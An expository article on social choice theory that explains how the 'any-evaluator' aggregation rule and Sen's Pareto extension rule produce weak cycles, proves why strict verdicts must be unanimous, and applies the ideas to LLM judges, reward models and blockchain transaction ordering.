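# Cyclic group rankings from rules that accept an option when any evaluator prefers it

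## Rankings, panels and the meaning of a cycle

A group ranking combines the rankings of a panel's members into a single ranking for the panel. It is cyclic when, for example, it ranks A at least as high as B, B at least as high as C, and C above A. This can happen even when every member ranks the options in a consistent order. The best-known example, described by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, comes from majority voting. A less familiar one comes from the any-evaluator rule, under which a panel ranks one option at least as high as another if at least one member does.

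Rules of this kind belong to social choice theory, which developed from the study of elections and committees. The same questions arise when AI developers ask several people or AI models to compare a system's answers.

### What it means for a panel to rank

Suppose three evaluators rank three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. An evaluator can be a person, an AI model or a single criterion such as accuracy, as long as it puts the answers in order. It is less clear what it means for the panel to rank A above B than for one evaluator to do so, because the panel has no opinion beyond those of its members. Someone has to choose a rule that combines the members' rankings into one for the group.

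The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that assigns one group decision to every possible combination of votes. Two procedures that always give the same results are therefore the same rule, even if their instructions differ. Even with only two options and three evaluators who must each take a side, there are eight combinations of votes and three possible outcomes for each (either option, or a tie), which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules, most of them unreasonable. The statement "the panel prefers A to B" is incomplete without the rule, because a different rule can reverse the panel's preference even if no evaluator changes her mind.

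Most work on the subject uses a framework that the economist Kenneth Arrow set up in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that each member supplies an ordering of all the options, possibly with ties, but doesn't report how strongly she prefers one to another. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add up the utilities of different people. He also required the group's result to be an ordering, so a rule that sometimes returns a cycle fails his conditions.

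### Better, tied and unranked

One relation is enough to define the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) follows the usual practice of starting from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that A is at least as good as B. Everything else depends on whether the reverse holds too:

- Strict preference, A ≻ B: A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- Tie, A ~ B: both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold.
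- Unranked: neither holds.

An evaluator might find answer A more accurate than B, find B and C equally accurate, and not yet have compared A with C. She then strictly prefers A to B, ranks B and C as tied, and leaves A and C unranked. Her weak preferences are A over B, B over C and C over B.

A tie is a verdict that two options are equally good, whereas an unranked pair has no verdict, though the two are easy to confuse because neither gives a winner. The lack of a verdict can be temporary, as with the evaluator who only needs to finish reading. It may also be permanent, as in the encyclopedia's example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Slightly improving one option helps to distinguish a tie from an unranked pair. If she thought the two losses were equal, sparing one minor pyramid should make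 her prefer the loss of the other pyramids to the loss of the panda, but it probably wouldn't.

The members of a panel may each have a firm verdict on A and B but disagree with one another. The panel can treat the conflict as a tie or leave the pair unranked, and the choice matters a good deal.

### Transitive, quasi-transitive and acyclic rankings

A ranking is transitive if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. An evaluator who ranks A above B and B level with C must then rank A above C.

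This most easily breaks down with ties. Someone who likes sweet coffee may be unable to taste the difference between 7 and 8 grams of sugar, or between 8 and 9, yet notice the difference between 7 and 9 and prefer 9. So 7 ties with 8 and 8 ties with 9, but 9 beats 7. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce discussed a similar coffee example in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version with a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Neighbouring cups taste the same, but the first and last taste obviously different.

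The coffee drinker's strict preferences are still transitive, because she has only one, for 9 grams over 7. A ranking is quasi-transitive if its strict preferences are transitive, even if its ties are not. Amartya Sen introduced the idea in 1969, while studying what happens to Arrow's theorem when the group's ranking has to meet weaker conditions.

Acyclicity is a weaker condition still. A ranking is acyclic if no chain of strict preferences returns to its starting point. If A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie, the ranking is acyclic but not quasi-transitive, because quasi-transitivity would require A to beat C. With finitely many options, acyclicity guarantees that at least one option is unbeaten. A path that always moves to a strictly better option can never revisit one, so it must eventually stop at an option that no other beats.

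The table below applies the definitions to five rankings. The second row is the coffee example, with A, B and C standing for 7, 8 and 9 grams.

| Ranking of A, B and C | Transitive | Quasi-transitive | Acyclic | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ C | yes | yes | yes | none |
| A ~ B, B ~ C, C ≻ A | no | yes | yes | weak cycle |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ~ C | no | no | yes | weak cycle |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | no | no | no | strict cycle |
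| C ≻ A, other two pairs unranked | yes | yes | yes | none |

The word "acyclic" can mislead. Acyclicity excludes only loops made entirely of strict preferences, while the encyclopedia entry uses "cyclic preferences" for any loop with a strict step. The coffee ranking is therefore both acyclic and cyclic, because 7 grams is at least as good as 8, 8 is at least as good as 9, and 9 is better than 7. It is safer to use separate names. A strict cycle is a loop in which every step is a strict preference. A weak cycle is a loop of weak preferences with at least one strict step and at least one tie.

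If every pair of options is ranked, with ties allowed, then a ranking is transitive exactly when it has neither sort of cycle. Suppose A ≽ B and B ≽ C hold but A ≽ C fails. Then C ≻ A, which completes a cycle. Conversely, if the ranking is transitive, A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C, which rules out C ≻ A. Applying transitivity repeatedly rules out longer cycles.

The cycle disappears if the tied pairs are left unranked instead. The last row of the table shows this case, keeping only the strict preference from the coffee example. The resulting relation is transitive, but with two pairs unranked, it is of little use as a full ranking.

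### Condorcet's majority cycle

Let the three evaluators rank the answers as follows, best first:

- Evaluator 1: A, B, C
- Evaluator 2: B, C, A
- Evaluator 3: C, A, B

The panel decides each pair by majority. Evaluators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, evaluators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and evaluators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority ranking is therefore a strict cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, even though each evaluator's ranking is transitive. Whichever option the panel picks, two of its three members prefer another. A panel of any size has the same cycle if its members split equally among these three rankings.

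A single person can have cyclic preferences too. The philosopher George Schumm described someone choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, and their other two balls seem equally attractive. Box 2 beats box 3 in the same way on green alone, and box 3 beats box 1 on blue alone. So the chooser prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The cycle depends on ties like those in the coffee example. Box 3's red ball seems as good as box 1's and as good as box 2's, even though box 1's is nicer than box 2's. Each colour therefore gives a weak cycle, with one strict preference and two ties, and combining the three colours makes every preference in the cycle strict.

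Every step in Condorcet's cycle overrules somebody. In the cycle that the any-evaluator rule produces, some steps are disagreements, which the rule treats as ties, and at least one step is unanimous. Its smallest form looks like the coffee example, with two ties and a strict preference that closes the loop. The coffee drinker's ties arise because she cannot tell neighbouring cups apart, whereas the evaluators may easily tell the options apart but disagree about which is better.

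### Scores and pairwise verdicts

A panel that gives each option a single number and ranks by the numbers cannot produce a cycle, because numerical order is transitive. If A's total is at least B's, and B's is at least C's, then A's is at least C's. A panel that settles each pair separately and then combines the verdicts can produce a cycle, because nothing in that procedure ensures that the verdicts are transitive.

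If each evaluator on Condorcet's panel gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and 0 to her last, each answer gets 3 points, and the result is a three-way tie where majority voting produced a cycle. This method goes back to Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. Its drawback is that an evaluator's points for A and B depend on where she places C, so adding or removing C can change how the panel ranks A against B. Arrow also questioned adding numbers from different people. Borda's points are based only on positions and don't measure strength of feeling, but a panel that adds up ratings out of ten has to assume that one member's 7 means about the same as another's.

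The guarantee holds only when the panel's ranking follows one set of numbers exactly. If the three evaluators wrote down their 2, 1 and 0, but the panel used those numbers only to see whom each evaluator favours in each pair, the majority cycle would return. A margin for ties has a similar effect. A panel that treats totals within one point of each other as equal will have 7 tied with 8, 8 tied with 9, and 9 ahead of 7.

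### The Bradley–Terry model, reward models and LLM judges

The standard tool for turning wins and losses into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each option one strength, and an option A with strength *a* beats an option B with strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). With strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and A beats C four times in five. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) contrasts this model with counting wins. The model estimates all the strengths jointly from all the comparisons, which makes it practical to rank hundreds of exam questions from a small share of the possible pairs.

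The model always gives the stronger option a better than even chance of winning, so it cannot represent a cycle. In Condorcet's panel, each of the three answers wins two thirds of its contests with the next. When the model is fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair from this panel, the best fit gives all three answers the same strength and predicts 50% for every contest. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) object to score-based models on this ground in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*. People with different tastes can have intransitive preferences as a group, and a model that assumes transitivity will then misdescribe them. The objection seems right, but it applies only where such cycles occur.

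A reward model applies the same idea to text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method. Engineers add a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person chose one answer and rejected the other. The model's probability for the chosen answer is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each strength written as e^*r*. Training minimises −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), which pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. A single reward model that scores each answer separately cannot rank answers in a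 circle, but a panel of several reward models can if it combines their verdicts pair by pair.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical prompts, including one for rating an answer from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and one for choosing the better of two answers. A judge can also rank a whole list. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that users can give a judge new criteria at any time, whereas a reward model's criteria depend on its training data.

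The question format affects how often a judge gives ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs in which a judge had given both answers the same score although a reference measure favoured one. When asked to compare the two answers directly, the judge picked a winner in 97.9% of pairs.

Ties can also come from how researchers handle a judge's inconsistency. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that judges often favoured whichever answer came first. When they swapped the order of deliberately similar answers, even GPT-4, the steadiest judge they tested, gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time. They therefore asked twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times and a tie otherwise. The two orders thus act as a panel of two evaluators,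 and any disagreement between them is recorded as if the answers were equally good.

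## The rule that accepts an option if any evaluator prefers it

Under the any-evaluator rule, a panel ranks A at least as high as B (A ≽ B) if at least one evaluator does. If evaluator 1 prefers A and evaluator 2 prefers B, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold, so the panel has a tie. The two-order procedure of Zheng and colleagues also records a disagreement as a tie, so it is this rule applied to a panel of two.

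In *Graph Aggregation*, Endriss and Grandi (2016) represent each evaluator's ranking as a set of arrows between options. The any-evaluator rule keeps every arrow that at least one evaluator drew. They call it the union rule, or a nomination rule, because one evaluator is enough to nominate an arrow. It is one of the quota rules, which keep an arrow if at least *q* of the *n* evaluators drew it. A quota of 1 gives the union rule, and a quota of *n* gives the intersection rule, which keeps only the arrows that every evaluator drew. Majority voting uses a quota between these two.

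### The mirror image of unanimity

Assume for now that every evaluator ranks every pair, with ties allowed. An evaluator who does not rank A at least as high as B must then strictly prefer B. So A ≽ B fails for the panel only if all the evaluators strictly prefer B. Writing ≽ᵢ and ≻ᵢ for the preferences of evaluator *i*:

A ≽ B ⇔ some evaluator has A ≽ᵢ B ⇔ not every evaluator has B ≻ᵢ A

The panel strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A fails. B ≽ A fails exactly when every evaluator strictly prefers A, which also guarantees A ≽ B. The panel's strict preferences are therefore those of the unanimity rule, and every other pair is a tie. A single vote for B is enough to make B weakly preferred to A and to prevent a strict preference for A. On a panel of ten, a 10–0 vote gives a strict preference, while 9–1 and 5–5 votes both give ties.

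Amartya Sen's version, known as the Pareto extension rule, differs slightly from the any-evaluator rule, but only when evaluators have ties of their own. Weymark (1984) states in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* that A ≽ B holds under Sen's version if at least one evaluator strictly prefers A, or if all of them rank A at least as high as B. The panel then strictly prefers A when at least one evaluator does and none prefers B. Suppose nine evaluators prefer A and the tenth finds A and B equally good. The any-evaluator rule gives a tie because the tenth evaluator ranks B as high as A, while Sen's version puts A first.

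Sen's version, the Pareto extension rule, is also a mirror image, but of a weaker kind of unanimity. *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) starts from the Pareto rule, under which A ≽ B holds only if everyone ranks A at least as high as B. It then defines the Pareto extension rule so that A ≽ B holds unless the Pareto rule puts B strictly above A.

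The difference matters when judges often give ties. A judge that rated all answers equally good would block every strict preference under the any-evaluator rule but would have no effect under Sen's version. Suzuki (2026), in *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals*, adapts Sen's version to rank people by what they achieve in groups, such as researchers with joint papers in several fields. In Suzuki's framework, the result must rank every pair but need not be transitive.

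### The smallest cycle

Suppose B is a long answer with a spelling mistake, A is the same answer with the mistake corrected, and C is a short answer. Evaluator 1 likes short answers and evaluator 2 likes long ones, but both would rather have the corrected version. Their rankings, best first, are:

- Evaluator 1: C, A, B
- Evaluator 2: A, B, C

| Pair | Evaluator 1 prefers | Evaluator 2 prefers | Panel |
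|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | A ≻ B |
| B and C | C | B | B ~ C |
| C and A | C | A | C ~ A |

The panel has B ≽ C because of evaluator 2 and C ≽ A because of evaluator 1. Transitivity would then require B ≽ A, but both evaluators rank A above B. The result is the weak cycle B ≽ C ≽ A ≻ B, in which each evaluator accepts only one of the two weak steps.

A weak cycle requires at least two evaluators and three options. With a single evaluator, the panel's ranking is the same as hers, which is transitive. With only two options, a weak cycle would need both A ≻ B and B ≽ A, which the definition of strict preference rules out.

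With three options and no individual ties, the cycle appears exactly when the evaluators all agree on one pair and on no other. The remaining option then ties with both members of that pair, which closes the loop. If they agree on nothing, all three options tie and the ranking is transitive. If they agree on exactly two pairs, the agreement must put one option above both of the others or below both, and those two tie, which is also transitive. (Agreement on A over B and on B over C would bring agreement on A over C with it.)

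Two evaluators can rank three options without ties in 36 ways, and 12 of these produce the cycle. If evaluators chose their rankings at random, the chance of a cycle would be one in three for a panel of two or three, 23% for a panel of four and less than 1% for a panel of ten, because the members of a large random panel rarely all agree on how to rank any two options. But real evaluators don't rank at random, and some options are plainly better than others. A panel of a hundred has the cycle if everyone prefers A to B, at least one person ranks C above both, and at least one ranks C below both.

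### Why the cycle is never strict

A strict cycle such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A cannot arise if the evaluators are consistent and rank every pair. Each strict step means that every evaluator strictly prefers the first option to the second. Each evaluator would therefore prefer A to B and B to C, and so A to C, which contradicts the last step, C ≻ A. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

The panel's strict preferences are also transitive, because if everyone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then everyone prefers X to Z. This makes the ranking quasi-transitive, so if there are finitely many options, at least one is unbeaten. In the example, A and C are both unbeaten.

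It also follows that every weak cycle contains one just like the example. A complete ranking with a weak cycle is not transitive, so there are options X, Y and Z with X ≽ Y, Y ≽ Z and Z ≻ X. If the first step were strict, Z ≻ X and X ≻ Y would give Z ≻ Y, contradicting Y ≽ Z. If the second were strict, Y ≻ Z and Z ≻ X would give Y ≻ X, contradicting X ≽ Y. The first two steps must therefore be ties. Checking groups of three is thus enough to find out whether the panel's ranking of fifty options has a cycle.

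One consistent evaluator is enough to prevent strict cycles, as long as all the evaluators rank every pair. Every step of a strict cycle is unanimous, so the whole cycle would have to appear in each evaluator's own ranking. If all the evaluators have the same strict cycle, the panel has it too. Heitzig, in *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences*, sees no problem in admitting voters with cyclic preferences, but warns that principles based on unanimity then need some care.

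Sen's version gives less protection against strict cycles than the any-evaluator rule. If each colour in George Schumm's boxes of ornaments, described earlier, is an evaluator, then for each pair of boxes one evaluator has a strict preference (red for 1 over 2, green for 2 over 3, blue for 3 over 1) and the other two are indifferent. Sen's version therefore gives the strict cycle 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1, while the any-evaluator rule declares all three boxes tied. Each colour's strict preferences are transitive but its ties are not, so Sen's version needs fully transitive evaluators to avoid strict cycles, whereas the any-evaluator rule does not.

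### Three rules that sound alike

"The panel accepts A over B if any evaluator prefers it" could describe at least three rules. Under the any-evaluator rule, the panel accepts A over B if at least one evaluator ranks A *at least as high* as B. Under a second rule, A beats B if at least one evaluator *strictly* prefers A. A and B then beat each other whenever two evaluators disagree about which is better, so "beats" can't be a strict preference in the usual sense.

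In the example, A beats B under this count, B and C beat each other, and A and C also beat each other. The results look like Condorcet's cycle if we notice only that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When no evaluator has ties, "at least as high" and "strictly prefers" pick out the same pairs, so the apparent strict cycle comes entirely from misreading weak preferences as strict ones. Checking every pair in both directions is enough to catch the mistake.

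A more cautious rule, which this report calls the no-objection rule, puts A above B if someone prefers A and nobody who ranks the pair prefers B. It leaves the pair unranked when evaluators disagree. The table compares the three rules for a panel of two.

| Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | At least one ranks it as high | At least one strictly prefers it | Someone prefers it and nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
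| A above B | A above B | A ≻ B | A beats B | A ≻ B |
| A above B | B above A | A ~ B | each beats the other | unranked |
| A above B | A and B tied | A ~ B | A beats B | A ≻ B |
| A above B | has not compared them | A ≻ B | A beats B | A ≻ B |

If every evaluator has a complete and transitive ranking, the no-objection rule produces no cycles of either kind. Its strict preferences are then the same as those of Sen's version, which are transitive, and it never ties options on which the evaluators disagree.

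In the last row, the any-evaluator rule gives a strict preference for A although only one evaluator has a view. Evaluator 2 hasn't ranked the pair, so nothing supports B ≽ A. The equivalence with unanimity fails here because it requires that anyone who doesn't rank B as high as A prefers A.

### Strict cycles from incomplete rankings

Endriss and Grandi use a small example to show that a union of rankings can fail to be transitive. One evaluator draws a single arrow from A to B, and another draws a single arrow from B to C. Each ranking is transitive, since one arrow cannot violate transitivity. Their union has both arrows but lacks the arrow from A to C that transitivity requires.

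Adding a third evaluator who ranks only C above A turns the panel's gap into a strict cycle, with A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. This could happen if three reviewers each read two of three submissions. No evaluator has contradicted herself or anyone else, and all three rules in the table give the same cycle. The proof that strict cycles are impossible fails here because each step depends on a different evaluator.

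The cycle is strict only because the rule counts a missing opinion as no objection. If the reviewers finished reading and ranked all three submissions, it would no longer be strict. The first might rank them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. These are the rankings on Condorcet's panel, which the any-evaluator rule turns into a three-way tie. The reviewers might complete their rankings differently and produce a weak cycle, but no set of complete, consistent rankings could produce a strict one.

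The panel could avoid the cycle by defining A ≽ B by the other half of the equivalence, so that it holds unless *every* evaluator strictly prefers B. A reviewer who hasn't read a submission would then block any strict preference involving it. All three submissions would tie, so the cycle would disappear, but the ranking would no longer reflect anything the reviewers had learned.

There is good reason to ignore evaluators who have no opinion. Heitzig argues that someone who leaves a pair unranked may want to leave the decision to people who know or care more about it, and that this is common and often sensible. He therefore includes majority rules that count only the evaluators who ranked the pair. One of these, with its threshold set to 100%, is the no-objection rule.

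*Ordering by Unanimity* (Canidio, 2026) has to deal with the resulting cycles when ordering transactions on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger used by many applications, and the order of the transactions in a block affects what they do. For example, an exchange may want cancellations of old orders to run before new orders arrive. Each application ranks only the transactions that interact with it. Canidio proposes an algorithm that follows the no-objection rule: if at least one application that ranks two transactions wants the first to run earlier, and none wants the reverse, the algorithm tries to run them in that order. The paper illustrates how this can fail with three applications that each rank one pair, like the three reviewers.

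A block's transactions have to run in some order, so the algorithm must break the cycle. It uses a default order, which might depend on the fees that users pay. Among the transactions on a cycle that more than one application has preferences about, it picks the one lowest in the default order. It then drops the comparisons between this transaction and the others in the same set of linked cycles, and runs it after them. Canidio calls this demotion. The algorithm repeats this step until no cycles are left.

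If the default order is A, B, C, the algorithm demotes C and orders the block A, B, C, which overrules the application that put C before A. If A is lowest in the default order instead, the algorithm demotes A and orders the block B, C, A, which overrules the application that put A before B. Any order overrules at least one of the three applications, and the default order determines which.

The algorithm never demotes a transaction that matters to only one application with preferences. Each application's preferences are transitive, so a cycle has to move from one application's ranking to another's and back. It can do this only through transactions that both applications rank, and it needs at least two of them. Every cycle therefore contains another transaction that the algorithm can demote instead.

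An attacker can exploit this by creating a cycle on purpose. Suppose two applications both rank transaction A above transaction B, so that A should run first. The attacker adds a transaction D that the first application ranks below B, and a transaction E that the second ranks above A. The attacker also adds a new application that ranks D above E. The rankings now form a cycle from A to B to D to E and back to A. If A is lowest in the default order, the algorithm demotes it and B runs before A, even though every application that ranks both still ranks A higher.

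Canidio describes the intransitivity as a direct consequence of Arrow's theorem, but the theorem alone doesn't seem to explain it. If every application ranked every transaction, the no-objection rule would be transitive, though it would leave pairs unranked when applications disagreed. The paper's better explanation is that a different set of applications judges each pair, so the preferences in a loop need not be consistent with each other. Canidio separately rules out Sen's version because it leaves ties that don't fit into a single order, and a block needs a complete order.

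### Is a disagreement a tie?

Both ties in the two-evaluator example are disagreements. Evaluator 1 thinks C is better than B, and evaluator 2 thinks the opposite, so one could reasonably object that the panel has never judged B and C equally good. If the panel leaves such pairs unranked, only A ≻ B remains and there is no cycle.

The small-improvement test from the pyramids and panda example supports the objection. A is B with a spelling mistake corrected, so if B and C were equally good, A should rank ahead of C. But evaluator 1 still prefers C, the short answer, so A and C also tie under the rule. By this test, B and C are unranked.

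Heitzig's account of ties supports the same conclusion. He suggests that a person who calls two options equally desirable can be understood as voting to accept both or neither. In the example, the unbeaten options are A and C, so the panel would keep C and reject B, even though B and C are tied under the rule.

The objection is right about what the evaluators believe, because a 9–1 vote does not mean the panel found the two answers equally good. Whether the cycle matters depends on how the panel uses its verdicts.

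Suppose the panel only wants to discard the options that everyone ranks below some other option. It rejects B and keeps A and C whether it calls the disagreements ties or leaves them unranked, so the cycle doesn't affect its decision. More generally, Weymark points out that when no evaluator has ties, the choice of label doesn't affect which options are unbeaten.

A panel could not publish these rankings as a list from best to worst, because C would have to be level with both A and B while A ranked above B.

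The cycle has its most direct effect when the panel treats X ≽ Y as permission to replace Y with X. If the panel starts with A, it may accept C because evaluator 1 prefers C to A, and then accept B because evaluator 2 prefers B to C. It then holds an answer that both evaluators consider worse than A, and this can happen even if neither evaluator considers any two answers equally good.

Bossert and colleagues discuss a condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, that forbids any loop of weak preferences containing a strict preference. They say it rules out the cycles that lead to a money pump, a series of exchanges that each seem acceptable but together leave someone worse off. The Pareto extension rule violates this condition.

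Treating options as unranked when evaluators disagree would protect the panel only if it then kept its current answer. If it allowed switches between unranked options, it could still go from A to C and from C to B.

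## Why the axioms of fair voting lead to this rule

Apart from a detail about individual ties, the any-evaluator rule follows from conditions that look reasonable for any fair vote. Sen discovered this while looking for a way around Arrow's theorem. The rule may still seem a strange choice, since it can take a panel from one answer to another that every member considers worse.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's weaker condition

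Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule satisfies all five of these conditions. The rule must handle every possible combination of individual rankings. It must always return a complete and transitive ranking. If every evaluator strictly prefers A to B, the panel must too. The panel's ranking of A and B must depend only on how the evaluators rank those two options. No evaluator may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the panel's. Majority voting breaks the second condition because it can produce Condorcet's cycle. Borda's points break the fourth because an evaluator's opinion of C affects the points she gives to A and B.

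Sen relaxed only the second condition. The panel still had to rank every pair, but its ranking only had to be quasi-transitive. In 1969 he showed that some rules then satisfy all five conditions, although, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noted that people would not generally find his example attractive. In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, he identified the conditions that leave this rule as the only possibility. Weymark gives them as follows:

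- Any rankings: the rule gives a result for every combination of complete and transitive individual rankings, including those with ties.
- Pair by pair: the panel's verdict on A and B depends only on how each evaluator ranks A and B. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Strong Pareto: if every evaluator ranks A at least as high as B, so does the panel. If at least one of them also strictly prefers A, the panel strictly prefers A.
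- Equal treatment: if the evaluators swap rankings with one another, the result stays the same.
- A complete and quasi-transitive result: the panel ranks every pair, and its strict preferences are transitive.
- Size: there are at least three options and a finite number of evaluators.

The Pareto extension rule (Sen's version of the any-evaluator rule) is the only rule that satisfies all of Sen's conditions. With three options and three evaluators, there are 13³ = 2,197 combinations of rankings, and each can lead to any of 27 complete results, so there are 27^2,197 possible rules, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

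The any-evaluator rule fails strong Pareto, but only when some evaluators rank options as tied. Without ties, the two rules are identical, and Arrow's weaker condition about unanimous strict preferences is enough to identify them uniquely. The restriction to three or more options matters because majority voting satisfies every other condition when there are only two.

### Why every strict verdict must be unanimous

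A group of evaluators is decisive if, for any two options, the panel strictly prefers one to the other whenever every member of the group does, regardless of what the other evaluators prefer. The Pareto condition makes the whole panel decisive, and the proof shows that no smaller group can be. The proof begins with the case where no evaluator ranks any options as tied.

1. A group that wins on one pair wins on all of them. Suppose the panel ranks A above B when everyone in the group prefers A and everyone else prefers B. Let the group's members rank the options A, B, C, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. The panel then has A ≻ B, and it has B ≻ C because everyone agrees on that pair. Quasi-transitivity gives A ≻ C. The others could have ranked A and C either way, so the group can always get A ranked above C. If the group's members instead rank the options C, A, B, and everyone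 else puts A last, the same reasoning gives C ≻ B. Repeating the argument covers every pair.

2. If two groups are decisive, so are the members they share. Call the groups G and H. Let the evaluators in both groups rank the options A, B, C, those only in G rank them C, A, B, those only in H rank them B, C, A, and those in neither rank them C, B, A. Everyone in G prefers A to B, and everyone in H prefers B to C, so the panel has A ≻ B ≻ C and therefore A ≻ C. But only the evaluators in both groups prefer A to C, so by step 1 they are decisive. If nobody belonged to both groups, the panel would rank A above C when everyone preferred C, which the Pareto condition forbids.

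3. Equal treatment leaves only the whole panel. If some group of nine were decisive on a panel of ten, every group of nine would be. Applying step 2 repeatedly would make their shared members decisive, but no evaluator belongs to all ten groups. The same argument rules out every smaller group.

4. Every disagreement is therefore a tie. If the panel ranked A above B despite an objection, the evaluators who preferred A would be decisive by step 1, which contradicts step 3. The panel can't rank B above A either, so completeness leaves only a tie.

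The argument needs one addition if some evaluators rank some options as tied. Suppose the panel ranks A above B although someone prefers B. Add an option C, which the evaluators who prefer B place between B and A, and which everyone else places below both. Everyone prefers B to C, so the panel has A ≻ B ≻ C and therefore A ≻ C. But the evaluators who prefer B also prefer C to A, so the rest have prevailed against them and are decisive, which step 3 rules out. Strong Pareto settles the remaining pairs, where nobody disagrees. If someone prefers A and nobody prefers B, A wins, and if everyone ranks them level, they tie.

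The panel cannot avoid this by requiring nearly everyone's agreement. Suppose nine votes out of ten are enough for a strict preference. Eight evaluators rank the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. A beats B and B beats C, each by nine votes to one. Quasi-transitivity then requires A to beat C, but only eight evaluators prefer A to C.

Step 1 is a lemma that Sen called the spread of decisiveness. *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* (Piggins, 2017) uses the same lemma to give a simpler proof of a related result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. The property in step 2 comes from Bengt Hansson's 1976 work, which *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) extends to weaker conditions on the panel's ranking.

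### Gibbard's oligarchies

Gibbard's theorem covers rules that need not treat evaluators equally. Frederic Schick had proposed escaping Arrow's theorem by allowing a panel's ties to be intransitive. In reply, Gibbard (2014) showed in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* that every rule satisfying Arrow's other requirements then gives power to a single group of evaluators. The panel strictly prefers A to B if everyone in this group does, and has a tie if they disagree. Gibbard calls this a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of any single deputy in the old Polish parliament to stop legislation.

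This follows from the first two steps of the proof, which don't use equal treatment. On a finite panel, those steps imply that the evaluators who belong to every decisive group together form a decisive group, the oligarchy. The panel can't overrule any member of the oligarchy, because the evaluators who prevailed against her would then form a decisive group without her.

An oligarchy can have any number of members, from one to the whole panel. With one member, it is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense. Suppose two of five evaluators form the oligarchy. If both prefer A to B, the panel ranks A above B, even if the other three prefer B. If one prefers A and the other prefers B, the panel ranks them as tied, however the other three vote. The other three can affect the result only if at least one of the two is indifferent between A and B.

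Under the any-evaluator rule, the oligarchy is the whole panel. The group strictly prefers one option to another when all evaluators agree, and any evaluator can prevent this by disagreeing. Equal treatment rules out a smaller oligarchy, because its members would have a power that the other evaluators lack.

Arrow's own theorem now follows. If an oligarchy has two or more members, one member can rank the options C, A, B while the others rank them A, B, C, which gives the weak cycle from the earlier example. Requiring ties to be transitive as well therefore leaves only oligarchies with one member, who is a dictator.

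### Do transitive strict preferences matter if ties are not transitive?

Once Sen allows intransitive ties, he needs a reason to keep strict preferences transitive. Arrow first defended transitivity as part of rational choice. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this standard was meant for individuals, not groups. Arrow replied in 1963 that when a group's ranking is transitive, its choice doesn't depend on the path taken to reach it.

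Charles Plott made this idea precise in 1973. If a panel divides the options into batches, keeps the unbeaten options from each batch, and then chooses from those, its final choice should not depend on how it divided the options. Plott showed that quasi-transitivity guarantees this.

Acyclicity alone does not guarantee the same result for every order of comparison. If A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ~ C, a panel that considers all three together keeps only A. If it compares A with B first, it discards B and then keeps both A and C, because only B beats C. Quasi-transitivity prevents this by requiring A to beat C. The guarantee still depends on keeping every unbeaten option from each batch, and the result can vary if the panel keeps only one, chosen arbitrarily.

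A panel that accepts this kind of path dependence can avoid vetoes, provided it has more members than options. Under the nine-vote rule, a panel of ten declares a tie whenever neither option gets nine votes, so no single evaluator can block a strict verdict. Each step of a strict cycle can have at most one objector, and every consistent evaluator must object to at least one step, so a strict cycle needs at least ten options. With nine or fewer, some option is always unbeaten.

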